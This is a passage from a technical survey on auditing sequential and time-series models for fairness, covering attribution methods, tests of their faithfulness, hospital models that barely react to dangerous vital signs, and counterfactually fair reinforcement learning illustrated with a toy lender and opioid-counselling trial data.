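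An auditor cannot replace a bank's fraud model with an additive one, but can fit an additive model to the bank's scores and measure how much of their variation it fails to reproduce. If the additive model fits well, interactions are unlikely to distort the asymmetric values much. Kelen and colleagues conclude that the method generally performs well, and recommend checking for these cases rather than abandoning it.

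### Misleading links from conditional replacement

Conditioning can also distort attributions through collider bias, a misleading association that appears when an analyst conditions on a shared effect of two variables. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise blood glucose. If glucose is high and the patient ate a large breakfast, the breakfast may explain the result, so diabetes becomes less likely. Ordinary Shapley values with conditional replacement therefore give a large breakfast a negative attribution, as if it protected against diabetes.

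In this example, the negative attribution is a reasonable description of the prediction, since a good model should lower its estimate after a large breakfast. The mistake is to read it as a fact about diabetes. Similarly, in an audit, a negative attribution for age in a fraud model describes how the model uses age and does not show that older people commit less fraud.

Collider bias can also make a model appear to use gender when it doesn't. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply to a college, and half of each group has high test scores. A model admits exactly the applicants with high scores, so it ignores gender and admits the same share of each group. All the women apply to engineering, but men apply there only if they have high scores. Among engineering applicants, all of the men and half of the women have high scores, so the overall admission rate is two thirds. If the method adds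 department first and gender second, gender gets an attribution of 1/3 for the men in engineering and −1/6 for the women.

The engineering example shows that a list of protected attributes and resolving variables is not always enough for an audit, although Frye and colleagues say that an auditor needs only this list and not the full causal graph. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that data alone cannot in general determine whether unresolved discrimination exists, which leads to the same conclusion. An auditor who finds a large value for gender when it is placed after department should therefore examine what else influences the choice of department. Independent replacement is a useful check because it gives gender a value of zero in this example.

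Martin and Haufe's solution sets the other inputs from outside and observes the input of interest. In the breakfast example, the resulting values give carbohydrates no credit. They also tested a version of asymmetric values that explains the outcome instead of the model's output. It worked well on the breakfast example but treated indirect effects inconsistently. It gave credit to variables that indirectly caused the outcome but not to variables that the outcome indirectly caused.

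Martin and Haufe's method has practical drawbacks for an audit. It requires a known causal graph and, for each input, two fitted models for every combination of the other inputs. Its values do not generally sum to the score minus a baseline, so an auditor could not use them to divide a gap among the inputs. The method was designed to study how inputs relate to the real outcome, so it is more useful for judging whether a proxy is a plausible reason for a decision than for tracing what a model did.

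### Computing the values

*shapr* (2025) describes a package for R and Python that computes both asymmetric and causal values. The user supplies a partial causal order, and can place inputs at the same level if their order is unknown. For causal values, the user must also state for each level whether its inputs are related because of a hidden common cause.

Using only the orders that respect the causal graph can reduce computation. In a mobile network with ten groups of inputs, Kelen and colleagues found 1,134 such orders, but these required only 62 different sets of inputs, and so only 62 fitted models. *Beyond Shapley* (2026) shows that exact asymmetric Shapley values are sometimes quick to compute even where ordinary Shapley values are intractable. For more complicated causal graphs, it estimates the asymmetric values by sampling the permitted orders at random.

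The auditor is still responsible for choosing the causal order. If experts disagree about whether payments are an acceptable reason for a gap, or whether group membership affects payments at all, the auditor should compute the values under each defensible order and report the range. For the toy lender, the range is 0 to 0.525, so reporting a single number would hide the disagreement.

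## Testing whether a trace reflects the model

Choosing a causal order determines what a trace should measure, but the trace can still misrepresent the model. Faithfulness is how well attributions match what the model does when its inputs change. An auditor has to test faithfulness for each model, because a method that works on one network can fail on another.

### Gradients, occlusion and attention

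A gradient trace uses the slope of the score with respect to each cell, measured at the person's actual history, instead of Shapley values. It takes little computation but requires access to the model's weights. For the toy lender's group B applicant, the gradients for group membership are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 over the three months, the same as the TimeSHAP trace.

Gradients can miss an input's effect where the score is flat. Suppose the lender caps scores at 1.4. The applicant's uncapped score is 1.6, so a small change in any input has no effect and every gradient is zero. Yet an applicant from group A with the same payments scores 1.25, so group membership still adds 0.15 to the capped score.

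Integrated gradients avoid this problem by averaging the slope along a straight path from a baseline $b$ to the actual input $x$. Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026), in *Time series saliency maps*, give a formula equivalent to

$$\phi(i)=(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1 m_i\bigl(b+s\,(x-b)\bigr)\,ds$$

where $m_i$ is the slope of the score with respect to input $i$, and $s$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The attributions add up to the score minus the baseline score. However, the path passes through inputs that no person has, such as a group code of 0.5.

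Occlusion replaces a cell with its baseline value and records the change in the score. It doesn't need the weights, but it can miss an effect that several cells share. The table compares the methods on the capped lender, with group A as the baseline and the payments unchanged:

| Method | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion, one cell at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
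| Integrated gradients | 0.021 | 0.043 | 0.086 | 0.150 |
| Shapley values | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.075 | 0.150 |

Occluding any single month leaves the uncapped score at 1.4 or more, so the capped score doesn't change. Occluding all three months together gives the correct 0.15.

Attention traces apply only to models with attention, such as transformers. For each event, the model computes weights that sum to 1 and mixes information from other events in those proportions. A large weight does not guarantee a large effect. An event with a weight of 0.9 and information worth 0.01 to the score contributes 0.009, while an event with a weight of 0.1 and information worth 1 contributes 0.1. Attention weights also do not show whether an event raised or lowered the score, and they cannot separate group membership from the rest of an event unless group membership has its own token.

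Even a faithful trace can be uninformative if the model responds to a pattern instead of particular moments. Kechris and colleagues built a network that separates slow waves from fast ones. Integrated gradients highlighted points at regular intervals, which did not make it clear that the network was detecting frequency. When they computed the attributions by frequency, the relevant frequency stood out. A lender's model could respond to whether wages arrive weekly or monthly, and a month-by-month trace might not reveal this.

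### Deleting and inserting cells

The standard test of a trace deletes the cells with the highest attributions first and records how quickly the score falls. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) describes a version that ranks the inputs once, replaces them one at a time and computes the area under the curve of the classifier's accuracy, with random and reversed rankings as controls. The score is a better measure than accuracy for an audit, because an audit concerns what influences the decision.

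Without the cap, the toy applicant's six cells have attributions of 1.00, 0.25 and 0 for payments and 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 for group membership. Deleting them from largest to smallest lowers the score from 1.6 to 0.6, then 0.35, 0.15, 0.05 and 0. The area under the curve, where smaller is better, is 0.325, compared with an average of 0.8 for random orders and 1.275 for the reversed order.

The test has a serious weakness in a fairness audit, because its result depends mostly on the largest attributions. Suppose a faulty trace gives group membership zero in every month but ranks the payments correctly. Even with the least favourable order for the tied cells, the area is only 0.433, so the trace still looks much better than random. The auditor should therefore also run the test on the protected attribute's cells alone and check the size of the change in score. If the trace attributes 0.35 to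 group membership, switching the whole row to group A should lower this lender's score by 0.35.

An insertion test starts from the baseline and restores the highest-ranked cells first. It can reveal effects that deletion misses. In the capped lender, deleting the month-three group code leaves the score at 1.4, but inserting it into an otherwise identical group A history raises the score from 1.25 to 1.4.

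Some deletion tests measure prediction error, including the one Kim and Park used to compare their method with TimeSHAP. These tests can give the wrong answer for the people an auditor cares about most. If group membership pushes someone's score too high, deleting it improves the prediction. A trace that correctly identified group membership as an influence would then do badly on a test where higher error after deletion counts as success.

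#### Choosing what replaces a deleted cell

The result of a test can depend on what value replaces a measurement. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested traces of intensive-care models in three ways: removing measurements entirely, replacing them with the training set's median, or replacing them with the same patient's nearest measurement in time. They treat the last as the main test because it produces the most realistic patient data.

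The realistic option of replacing a value with the nearest other entry doesn't work for a fixed attribute. A patient's race is the same in every entry, so the replacement changes nothing and race appears to have no effect on the model's output. An auditor should switch a fixed attribute to another real value across the whole history, and use nearby values only for inputs that change over time.

### Repeating with new seeds and baselines

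Methods that sample altered histories give slightly different traces on each run, but TimeSHAP's event attributions varied considerably in the bank fraud study. Repeating the calculation on the same model with new random seeds shows how much of a trace is noise. Retraining the model with a new seed is a different test, because the two models may use an attribute differently, in which case their traces may differ and both be right.

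An average that is stable across seeds can hide failures for individuals. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) compared attribution rankings with random order on 30 sales series. The rankings' average advantage was 0.217 for deletion and 0.271 for insertion, and both were statistically significant with all five seeds. But the deletion advantage had a standard deviation of 0.24 across series. If the advantages are roughly normally distributed, the ranking did no better than random on about 18% of series for deletion. The reported test statistic for insertion implies a standard deviation of about 0.45, so the same assumption gives about 27%.

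A fairness audit should report how often the trace fails separately for each group, because a method that works for most customers could fail for a small minority without changing the average much.

Another check is to change the baseline. In the capped lender, integrated gradients attribute 0.15 to group membership if the baseline changes only the group. If the baseline also sets the payments to zero, the attribution rises to 0.306, because much of the path then lies below the cap. Both numbers are correct for their baselines, but only 0.15 is the difference in output between this applicant and an otherwise identical member of group A. If a conclusion holds for one baseline but not another, the auditor should report both results.

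### Planting a known dependence

In the tests so far, the auditor does not know the correct trace. Planting a dependence supplies one. An auditor with query access can do this without retraining the model:

1. Give each person a made-up code of 0 or 1 at random, the same in every month, and keep it out of the model's inputs.
2. Add 0.3 times the month-two code to the score that the model returns.
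3. Trace the made-up code through the combined system, with a baseline of 0.

For someone with a code of 1, the trace should show 0.3 in month two and zero in every other month. An exact Shapley calculation with independent replacement always passes this test because of the linearity axiom, so a failure points to sampling error, pruning or grouping. Moving the dependence to the first month of a long history shows whether TimeSHAP's pruning hides it. Conditional replacement would fail the test because it spreads a fixed code's credit over the months.

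A harder version adds 0.3 only if the code is 1 and a payment is late. Tracing a made-up code that has no effect is also useful, because the spread of its attributions around zero shows how large a real attribute's attribution must be before an auditor can distinguish it from noise.

The planted pattern should not have the same structure that the method assumes. Kim and Park tested whether their method could recover patterns planted in artificial data, but the patterns were groups of features over segments of time, which is also how their method divides a history. They acknowledge that this may favour their method.

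Researchers can also plant the dependence in the training data, though a failure is then harder to interpret. In *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2026) trained transformers to forecast simulated time series with known causes. They then used a gradient-based method to identify which past values the forecasts depended on. The method's F1 score, which is 1 if it finds every true cause and nothing else, was 0.95 for linear data with ten variables but 0.40 for one kind of nonlinear data.

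The low score could mean that the transformer never learned the causes or that the trace missed them. To compare the trace with the model, Wang and colleagues changed each input by one standard deviation and measured the effect on the forecast. These effects correlated strongly with the attributions even for nonlinear data, so the low score was probably due largely to what the model had learned. Planting the dependence directly in the score avoids this ambiguity.

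### A benchmark of ten methods

The broadest recent comparison is *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation* (2026), by Pandey, Katariya and colleagues at the bank Capital One. They tested ten explanation methods on models that predict what users will watch. One task, using the KuaiRand dataset, was to predict whether a user would watch a short video for at least 18 seconds. The other, using the MovieLens dataset, was to predict the next film in a user's history.

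Deleting steps can produce histories unlike any in the model's training data, so a change in its output may only reflect the unfamiliar input. Pandey and colleagues addressed this by training two models with the same architecture. Model A learned from complete histories and supplied the attributions. Model B learned from histories with 5% of the steps blanked out at random, to prepare it for missing steps.

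They sorted the steps in each history by attribution and divided them into groups of 5%. They then blanked out one group at a time and recorded model B's average predicted probability. The faithfulness score is the correlation

$$c_f=\operatorname{corr}\left(\bar\phi_g,\;y_g\right)$$

where $\bar\phi_g$ is the average attribution in group $g$ and $y_g$ is the average probability with that group blanked out. If the attributions are faithful, blanking out the highest-ranked steps gives the lowest probability, so the best score is −1. A random ranking should score close to 0, and a positive score means that the ranking is backwards.

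| Method and model | KuaiRand, 100 steps | KuaiRand, 1,000 steps | MovieLens, 200 steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Integrated gradients, convolutional network | −0.972 | −0.908 | −0.952 |
| KernelSHAP, convolutional network | −0.978 | −0.823 | −0.867 |
| Attention tracing, plain transformer | +0.930 | +0.178 | −0.951 |
| Grad-SAM, plain transformer | −0.825 | −0.308 | −0.986 |
| Random ranking | −0.071 | +0.064 | −0.012 |

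Integrated gradients did well throughout. Attention tracing, which combines attention weights across layers, ranked steps in almost the reverse order of their importance on the shorter KuaiRand histories, so an auditor relying on it would have looked at the steps that mattered least. The same method on the same type of transformer was highly faithful on MovieLens, so a method that does well on one dataset may not do well on another.

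The score for Grad-SAM, which weights attention by gradients, weakened from −0.825 to −0.308 on the long histories. Pandey and colleagues attribute this to attention spreading more evenly as histories grow, which makes important steps harder to pick out. Length cannot be the whole explanation, because the score was −0.368 at 500 steps but recovered to −0.666 at 750, and Grad-SAM scored −0.983 at 1,000 steps on SASRec, a transformer designed for recommendation.

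Pandey and colleagues tested gradient methods only on the convolutional network, which detects local patterns with sliding filters, and attention methods only on transformers. Their results therefore do not show that integrated gradients would beat attention on the same model. They also ranked whole steps, whereas an auditor needs to separate the protected attribute from everything else in a step. And because the score is a correlation, doubling every attribution would leave it unchanged.

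Using a second model creates another problem for fairness audits, because two models trained on the same data can make similar predictions while one relies on race and the other on postcode. A trace that correctly describes the first model could then fail when tested on the second. An auditor can use a second model to compare methods, but should also change the inputs of the model that makes the decisions.

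TimeSHAP was not among the ten methods, but *NVExplain* (Li, Ravikiran and Gautam, 2026) included it in a test of a forecasting model. A method passed on a forecast step if replacing its highest-ranked past values with averages changed the forecast enough, and by more than replacing random or low-ranked values did. TimeSHAP passed on 99.1% of forecast steps on an industrial dataset but only 44.4% on an illness dataset, where integrated gradients passed on 76.1%. On weather data, TimeSHAP passed on 64.8% and integrated gradients on 48.5%. Attention did worse than a random ranking on two of the four datasets. The best method evidently depends on the data, which is a good reason to test several on the audited model.

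### When traces favour recent steps

Wang and colleagues found that the transformer tended to give higher attributions to the latest steps, even when earlier steps contained true causes. They say this is mainly because the design of transformers makes the model focus on recent inputs.

The evidence for this tendency comes from small simulations with five variables and at most two steps of history. In larger linear simulations, with delays of up to 50 steps between cause and effect, the same approach had an F1 score of 0.98. The method can therefore detect old causes, but it may understate their size. Pandey and colleagues found that the emphasis on recent steps also depends on the task. Integrated gradients were roughly level across the KuaiRand histories but peaked at the latest steps on MovieLens.

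A trace that favours recent steps may be accurate. The toy lender, for example, gives month three four times the weight of month one. To test a trace, the auditor can change an old cell and a recent cell by the same amount and compare the resulting changes in the score with the trace. If they agree, the model itself favours recent inputs. If the old cell affects the score more than the trace shows, the trace is biased. This check is especially important for medical models that receive sex and race only at the start of a sequence.

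### The case against per-cell scores

A more fundamental objection is that no set of scores for individual cells can faithfully explain a time-series model as a whole. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues this for forecasting models. The paper requires an explanation to distinguish past values that directly affect the forecast from those that matter only because they influence later values.

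The argument rests on two conditions. First, two models that behave identically on all realistic data must receive the same attributions. Second, an input must get zero if it adds nothing once all the other inputs are known. The paper tests these conditions with two months of one variable, $x_1$ and $x_2$, where $x_2$ depends on $x_1$:

$$f_1=\beta x_2,\qquad f_2=\beta x_2+\gamma x_1,\qquad f_3=\beta x_2+\gamma(x_2-\delta x_1)$$

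For $f_3$, the data always satisfy $x_2=\delta x_1$, so the last term is zero and $f_3$ gives the same forecasts as $f_1$. The attribution to $x_1$ should therefore be zero for $f_1$ and $f_3$ and positive for $f_2$. The reported results are:

| Method | $f_1$ (should be 0) | $f_2$ (should be positive) | $f_3$ (should be 0) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
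| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| FIT and WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

These numbers contradict one of the paper's main claims. According to its first theorem, Shapley methods, including TimeSHAP, give credit to $x_1$ in a model like $f_1$, but the table shows zero for both KernelSHAP and TimeSHAP. The theorem's reasoning works for conditional replacement but not for independent replacement, which gives zero credit to an unused input.

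The result for $f_3$ reflects a disagreement about what to measure. The formula contains $x_1$, and the forecast would change if the usual relationship between the months no longer held. An auditor might well want to know this before the model is used on a new population. FIT and WinIT, which fill in removed values with realistic predictions, avoid crediting $x_1$ in $f_3$ but miss its effect in $f_2$.

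The second condition also gives an unacceptable result for fixed attributes. If a person's group code is the same every month, any one month's code adds nothing once the others are known, so every cell must get an attribution of zero. Yet switching the whole row changes the toy lender's score by 0.35. Taking the total from the feature-level attribution avoids this problem.

The argument therefore does not rule out per-cell scores for tracing an individual decision, which it was not designed to address. It does show that a deletion test cannot establish whether an input acts directly or through other inputs. The paper proposes replacing single scores with a table of influences between variables over time, but acknowledges that nobody has yet found a way to fill one in that meets both conditions. It also suggests a check on real data that is already useful. If an explanation marks an input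 as irrelevant, changing that input alone should leave the output unchanged.

### Safety-critical attributes as a known answer

Auditors rarely know in advance how much a protected attribute should influence a real model. But they do know that a safety-critical attribute must have a substantial influence, and often in which direction. A near-zero trace for such an attribute therefore indicates a failure, because either the model ignores the attribute or the trace has missed its effect.

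Suppose a prescribing aid uses the toy lender's recurrence and receives a patient's allergy only at step 1. Each step halves the hidden state, so by step 8 the allergy has a weight of

$$0.5^7\approx0.008$$

A faithful trace would show 0.008 for the allergy, and deleting the allergy would lower the score by the same amount. The trace would pass every test in this section even though the allergy had almost no effect on the aid's score. If the aid received the allergy at every step, the allergy's total weight would be about 1.99.

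To find the cause of a near-zero trace, the auditor should compare the model's scores with and without the allergy. If the score hardly changes, the problem is in the model, but if it changes a lot, the trace is wrong. Checking the trace alone is not enough, even with an automatic check like the one Pardo and colleagues built for low blood pressure.

Published hospital models have failed this kind of test. In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) examined models that predict death in hospital from 48 hours of intensive-care data. They took data from real survivors with healthy vital signs and moved only one vital sign into a dangerous range.

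Two LSTMs barely reacted to abnormal glucose, low blood oxygen or very slow breathing. One, which processes each vital sign separately before combining them, gave an average risk of 0.05 for very rapid breathing, below the alarm threshold of 0.22. The two LSTMs classified 37.8% and 22.4% of the single-sign test cases correctly. Most neurons in the simpler LSTM also responded little or not at all to changes in glucose, which supports the conclusion that the model was not using glucose.

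A model's predicted risk could also change in the wrong direction. The Glasgow Coma Scale rates a patient's eye, movement and speech responses, with lower ratings for worse injuries. The LSTM with separate channels predicted a 0.58 risk of death for a patient with a movement rating of 3, but 0.01 for an otherwise identical patient with a rating of 1. Overall, the mortality models failed to recognise 66% of the injuries in the generated cases.

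That percentage depends on labels that Pias and colleagues mostly inferred from published healthy ranges. Doctors reviewed only 18 of the 177,507 test cases for this task. Real patients rarely have one dangerous vital sign for 48 hours while the others stay normal. But the flat responses to glucose and oxygen do not depend on the labels, and they are hard to excuse in a model meant to warn doctors.

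These failures also complicate a common way of judging traces. Yeo and colleagues checked whether the highest attributions fell on measurements that a standard clinical score treats as signs of severe organ failure. If a model ignores low oxygen, a faithful trace would do badly on that check, while an unfaithful one could look medically sensible. An auditor should use clinical knowledge to decide which inputs must matter, then vary those inputs at both dangerously low and dangerously high values, since a model may respond to only one end of the range.

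## Changing the attribute and recomputing the history

Changing one input shows how a model responds to that input, but a person in another group might also have had a different history. When group membership also raises the toy lender's missed-payment measure, the total difference between groups is 0.875. Changing the group code only in month three reveals just 0.20 of that difference.

A counterfactual history is an estimate of the history a person would have had with a different value of the protected attribute. The toy lender's decisions don't affect later payments, so the counterfactual history is easy to compute. A real loan can build or damage a credit record, so the auditor must also decide what happens to the earlier decisions when the attribute changes.

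### A definition for repeated decisions

*Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) extends counterfactual fairness from a single decision to the series of decisions made in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from experience which action to take at each step to earn the highest total reward. At step $t$, the system observes a person's state $s_t$, such as a pain score, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$. It selects actions using a rule called a policy, $\pi$. The protected attribute $z$ stays the same throughout.

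Let $h_t$ be the person's history up to the decision at step $t$: the attribute, all states so far, and all earlier actions and rewards. Write $h_t(z')$ for the counterfactual history up to the same decision, with the attribute changed to $z'$, and $\pi_t(a\mid h)$ for the chance that the policy chooses action $a$ after history $h$. The policy is counterfactually fair at step $t$ if, for every other value $z'$ and every action $a$,

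$$\pi_t\bigl(a\mid h_t(z')\bigr)=\pi_t(a\mid h_t)$$

To estimate $h_t(z')$, the auditor needs the person's background factors, meaning everything outside the model that shaped their states and rewards, such as an injury. The auditor infers these factors from the recorded history, changes the attribute, and predicts the states that would have followed if the earlier actions had stayed the same. A policy satisfies the definition overall if it satisfies it at every step.

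The calculation relies on four assumptions:

- No unmeasured confounding: given the recorded history, nothing unrecorded affects both an action and the state or reward that follows it.
- The Markov property: the next state and the reward depend only on the current state, the current action and the attribute.
- Recoverable background factors: the history determines their values exactly.
- Additivity: the background factors add to the expected state and reward, so someone two points above expectation in one group would be two points above it in the other.

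The first assumption is safest when a computer made the earlier decisions from recorded data alone. It is harder to defend when loan officers met the applicants, because an officer may have noticed something that isn't in the records.

### Reconstructing the states

Wang and colleagues first fit a model $\hat\mu(s,a,z)$ of the average next state, given the current state, action and attribute. They also estimate each group's average state at step 1. For each person and each alternative value $z'$, the first counterfactual state is

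$$\hat s_1(z')=s_1-\hat{\mathbb E}[S_1\mid z]+\hat{\mathbb E}[S_1\mid z']$$

and each later one is

$$\hat s_t(z')=s_t-\hat\mu(s_{t-1},a_{t-1},z)+\hat\mu(\hat s_{t-1}(z'),a_{t-1},z')$$

The first two terms of the second formula give the difference between the person's real state and the state the model expected. The last term is the state the model expects for someone with the other attribute and the counterfactual previous state. Because each state depends on the one before, the calculation has to start at step 1 and work forwards.

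Suppose an invented lender makes a small loan to anyone whose credit rating is at least 4. At step 1 the average rating is 5 in group A ($z=0$) and 3 in group B ($z=1$). After that, the average next rating is

$$\mu(s,a,z)=0.5s+a-z$$

where $a$ is 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal. An applicant from group B has a rating of 4 at step 1, gets the loan, and has a rating of 2.5 at step 2.

At step 1, the applicant is one point above the group B average, so the counterfactual rating is 4 − 3 + 5 = 6. At step 2, the expected rating is 0.5 × 4 + 1 − 1 = 2, so the applicant's rating is 0.5 higher than expected. Someone in group A with a previous rating of 6 and the same loan would have an expected rating of 0.5 × 6 + 1 − 0 = 4. Adding the 0.5 gives a counterfactual rating of 4.5.

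| Calculation | Rating at step 1 | Rating at step 2 | Decision at step 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Recorded history | 4 | 2.5 | Refuse |
| Correct only the latest step | 4 | 3.5 | Refuse |
| Recompute the whole history | 6 | 4.5 | Lend |

Recomputing the whole history shows that group membership affected the decision. An auditor who corrected only the latest step would conclude that it did not, because that correction removes the one-point penalty at that step but keeps the lower starting rating. Flipping the group code in the lender's current inputs would reveal even less, because the lender never uses the code.

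The result also depends on the assumption that group membership causes the whole two-point difference at step 1. If the difference arose because more members of group B live in regions with few employers, changing the applicant's group would leave the first rating at 4. The second rating would then be 3.5, and the decision would not change. Wang and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the attribute shares no causes with the states. An auditor who cannot defend that assumption should repeat the calculation with part or all of the initial difference left in place.

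Estimation errors also carry forward. In this example, an error of one point in the first counterfactual rating becomes half a point at step 2 and a quarter of a point at step 3. If the model multiplied the previous rating by 0.95 instead of 0.5, about 0.9 of a point would remain at step 3. The auditor should therefore take particular care with the estimates for step 1, especially for a small group.

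#### Using the reconstruction to train a policy

Wang and colleagues designed the reconstruction for training fair policies. They replace each recorded state with the set of states the person would have had under each value of the attribute. The applicant's set at step 2 is 4.5 for group A and 2.5 for group B. The same person in group A would have the same set, so any policy that uses only these sets and the past actions treats both versions of the person alike. Wang and colleagues prove that the best such policy needs only the latest set if the environment's rules do not change over time.

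Fairness in this sense does not determine which decision people get. For example, a rule that averaged the applicant's two ratings would produce 3.5, which is below the threshold of 4, and refuse the loan in both cases.

### Simulations and the opioid-counselling data

To measure unfairness, Wang and colleagues count how often the policy chooses different actions in two versions of the same history:

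$$\max_{z,z'}\frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i,t}\mathbf 1\left[A_{it}(z)\ne A_{it}(z')\right]$$

$A_{it}(z)$ is the action that person $i$ would receive at step $t$ with attribute value $z$. $N$ is the number of people, $T$ is the number of steps, and the indicator $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 when the actions differ. The result ranges from 0, when no decisions change, to 1, when all of them do. It does not show which group benefits, so an auditor should also count the changes in each direction.

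Wang and colleagues trained policies on simulated data from 100, 200, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 people over ten steps, in one linear and one nonlinear environment. They repeated each setting with 100 random seeds and tested the policies on 10,000 simulated people over 20 steps. The training data came from a rule that treated the two groups unequally, giving the action to about 20% of one and 80% of the other.

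A policy that omitted the attribute stayed highly unfair because the attribute still influenced the states. The policy became more unfair as the attribute's effect on states and rewards grew. The policies trained on reconstructed states were much fairer and improved with more data, but they earned less reward than a policy that used the attribute.

*PyCFRL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library for the method and reports results for a simulated example with 500 people and ten steps. The policy that used the attribute had an unfairness of 0.407, and the one that omitted it had 0.446. Training on reconstructed states reduced unfairness to 0.042, but total reward fell from about 8.6 to 7.4. This is a single example, but it shows that deleting the attribute can slightly increase unfairness, as in the earlier case of the insurer that priced cars by colour. The library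 requires every person to have the same number of steps, so most banks would have to trim their records to use it.

#### Calls to patients taking opioids

The real data come from PowERED, a trial of support for patients at risk of harm from opioids. Each week for 12 weeks, a reinforcement-learning system chose one of three calls for each patient: a recorded call of under five minutes, a recorded call of five to ten minutes, or a 20-minute call with a counsellor. In the reconstruction, the state was the patient's pain and how much it interfered with daily life. The reward was higher when patients reported less risky use of their medication.

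Wang and colleagues were concerned about ethnicity because earlier research found that Hispanic Americans, for cultural reasons, often report fewer pain conditions despite being more sensitive to pain. A system that relied on reported pain could give them fewer calls with a counsellor, even if it had no record of their ethnicity.

The analysis used 207 patients and ten random seeds. A policy that used ethnicity as an input had an unfairness of 0.39, meaning changing the patient's ethnicity changed 39% of its decisions. Omitting ethnicity reduced this to 0.21, and training on reconstructed states reduced it to 0.16. For education, the three figures were 0.44, 0.10 and 0.06. Policies that used the attribute tended to favour patients who were younger, better educated, male or non-Hispanic.

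Most of the improvement thus came from omitting the attribute, which the PowerED trial had already done. The additional gain for ethnicity was 0.05, about the same as the standard deviation of the omitted-attribute result across seeds. The data also show little about how much value a policy loses when it is made fair. In the education analysis, choosing calls at random had an estimated value of 56.61, compared with 57.09 for the policy that used education. If random choice does almost as well as the best policy, a fairness constraint can remove little benefit.

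### Matching ranks instead of adding differences

Additivity is a strong assumption because groups can differ in spread as well as in average. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, August 2026) replaces it with strict monotonicity, which requires each part of the state to rise with a single background factor but lets the size of the rise vary. In the counterfactual history, a person then keeps the same percentile among people with the same previous action and the corresponding previous state.

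Suppose the lender's first ratings follow normal distributions, with a standard deviation of 1 in group B and 2 in group A. Someone in group B with a rating of 2 is one point below average, at the 16th percentile. The additive method gives this person a counterfactual rating of 4, enough for a loan. Matching ranks gives a rating of 3, the 16th percentile of group A, so the lender refuses the loan.

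Zhang, Zeng and colleagues tested the method in 50 repetitions of a 20-step simulation that broke the additivity assumption. The method was fairer than every alternative except choosing actions at random. The additive method was less fair and earned less reward, and its results varied widely between repetitions. Two methods that corrected each step separately were also less fair, which supports recomputing the whole history.

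On the PowerED data, the results were mixed:

| Analysis and policy | Education | Ethnicity | Sex | Age |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2025, attribute omitted | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 2025, additive reconstruction | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 2026, attribute omitted | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 2026, additive reconstruction | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 2026, rank matching | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

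Rank matching did best for education and ethnicity, tied with the additive method for age, and did slightly worse than both alternatives for sex. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that sex may have little connection with reported pain in these data, in which case the reconstruction mostly adds estimation error.

Both analyses used the same 207 patients, but the additive method's unfairness for education was 0.06 in one and 0.14 in the other. In the 2026 analysis, the additive method was no better for ethnicity than omitting the attribute. Nobody can observe the patients' counterfactual histories, so each analysis had to estimate them to measure unfairness. The 2026 analysis estimated them with rank matching, which may favour the policies that were also trained with rank matching. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of their fairness figures depends on these estimates.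 An auditor should measure every policy with both additive and rank-matching estimates, and treat a result that holds under only one as uncertain.

### What holding past decisions fixed leaves out

Both methods keep the earlier actions as they were. To see the consequences, follow the invented lender's applicant to step 3. The lender refused a loan at step 2, so the expected rating is 0.5 × 2.5 + 0 − 1 = 0.25. Suppose the actual rating is 1.25, one point better than expected. With the refusal held fixed, the counterfactual rating is

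$$0.5\times4.5+0-0+1=3.25$$

The lender would refuse in both histories, so the decision at step 3 passes the test. But the applicant would have received the loan at step 2 if they had been in group A. With that loan included, the counterfactual rating is 4.25 and the lender would lend again. The group B applicant's refusal at step 3 therefore results from an earlier unfair refusal, and the definition does not count this as unfairness at step 3.

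If one model made all three decisions, the audit would still catch the unfairness at step 2. The gap is more serious when a lender introduces a new model at step 3, because that model could pass an audit of its own decisions while relying on ratings that the old model's discrimination had lowered.

Wang and colleagues hold past actions fixed. They argue that past actions cannot be undone, and that letting them change with the attribute would make the definition depend on the rule that made the earlier decisions. They also offer a stricter version, which requires the same decision for every possible sequence of past actions.

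The stricter version is too restrictive for most audits. It applies even to different treatment sequences for the same person with the same attribute, so a doctor could not adjust a prescription based on how the patient responded to an earlier drug.

The objection about the earlier rule is reasonable when a developer wants to train a new policy, but it is weaker in an audit, which often examines the effect of that rule. If the lender still has its old model, the auditor can run it on the counterfactual history to recompute each decision in turn. If loan officers made the decisions, the auditor has to estimate what they would have decided, which adds uncertainty.

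An auditor should report both calculations, one with past decisions held fixed and one with them replayed. For the applicant at step 3, the recorded rating is 3 points lower than the rating when decisions are replayed. Two of those points remain when the refusal is held fixed, and the third comes from the refusal. The fixed calculation suits claims about the current decision rule, and the replayed one claims about how the whole process affected the applicant.

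### Following effects through earlier decisions

Hu and Zhang (2022), in *Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, define long-term fairness in a way that includes earlier decisions. They use a causal graph that repeats at each time step. The protected attribute affects a person's initial features, the features affect the decision, and the features and decision together affect the next features. The long-term gap is the difference

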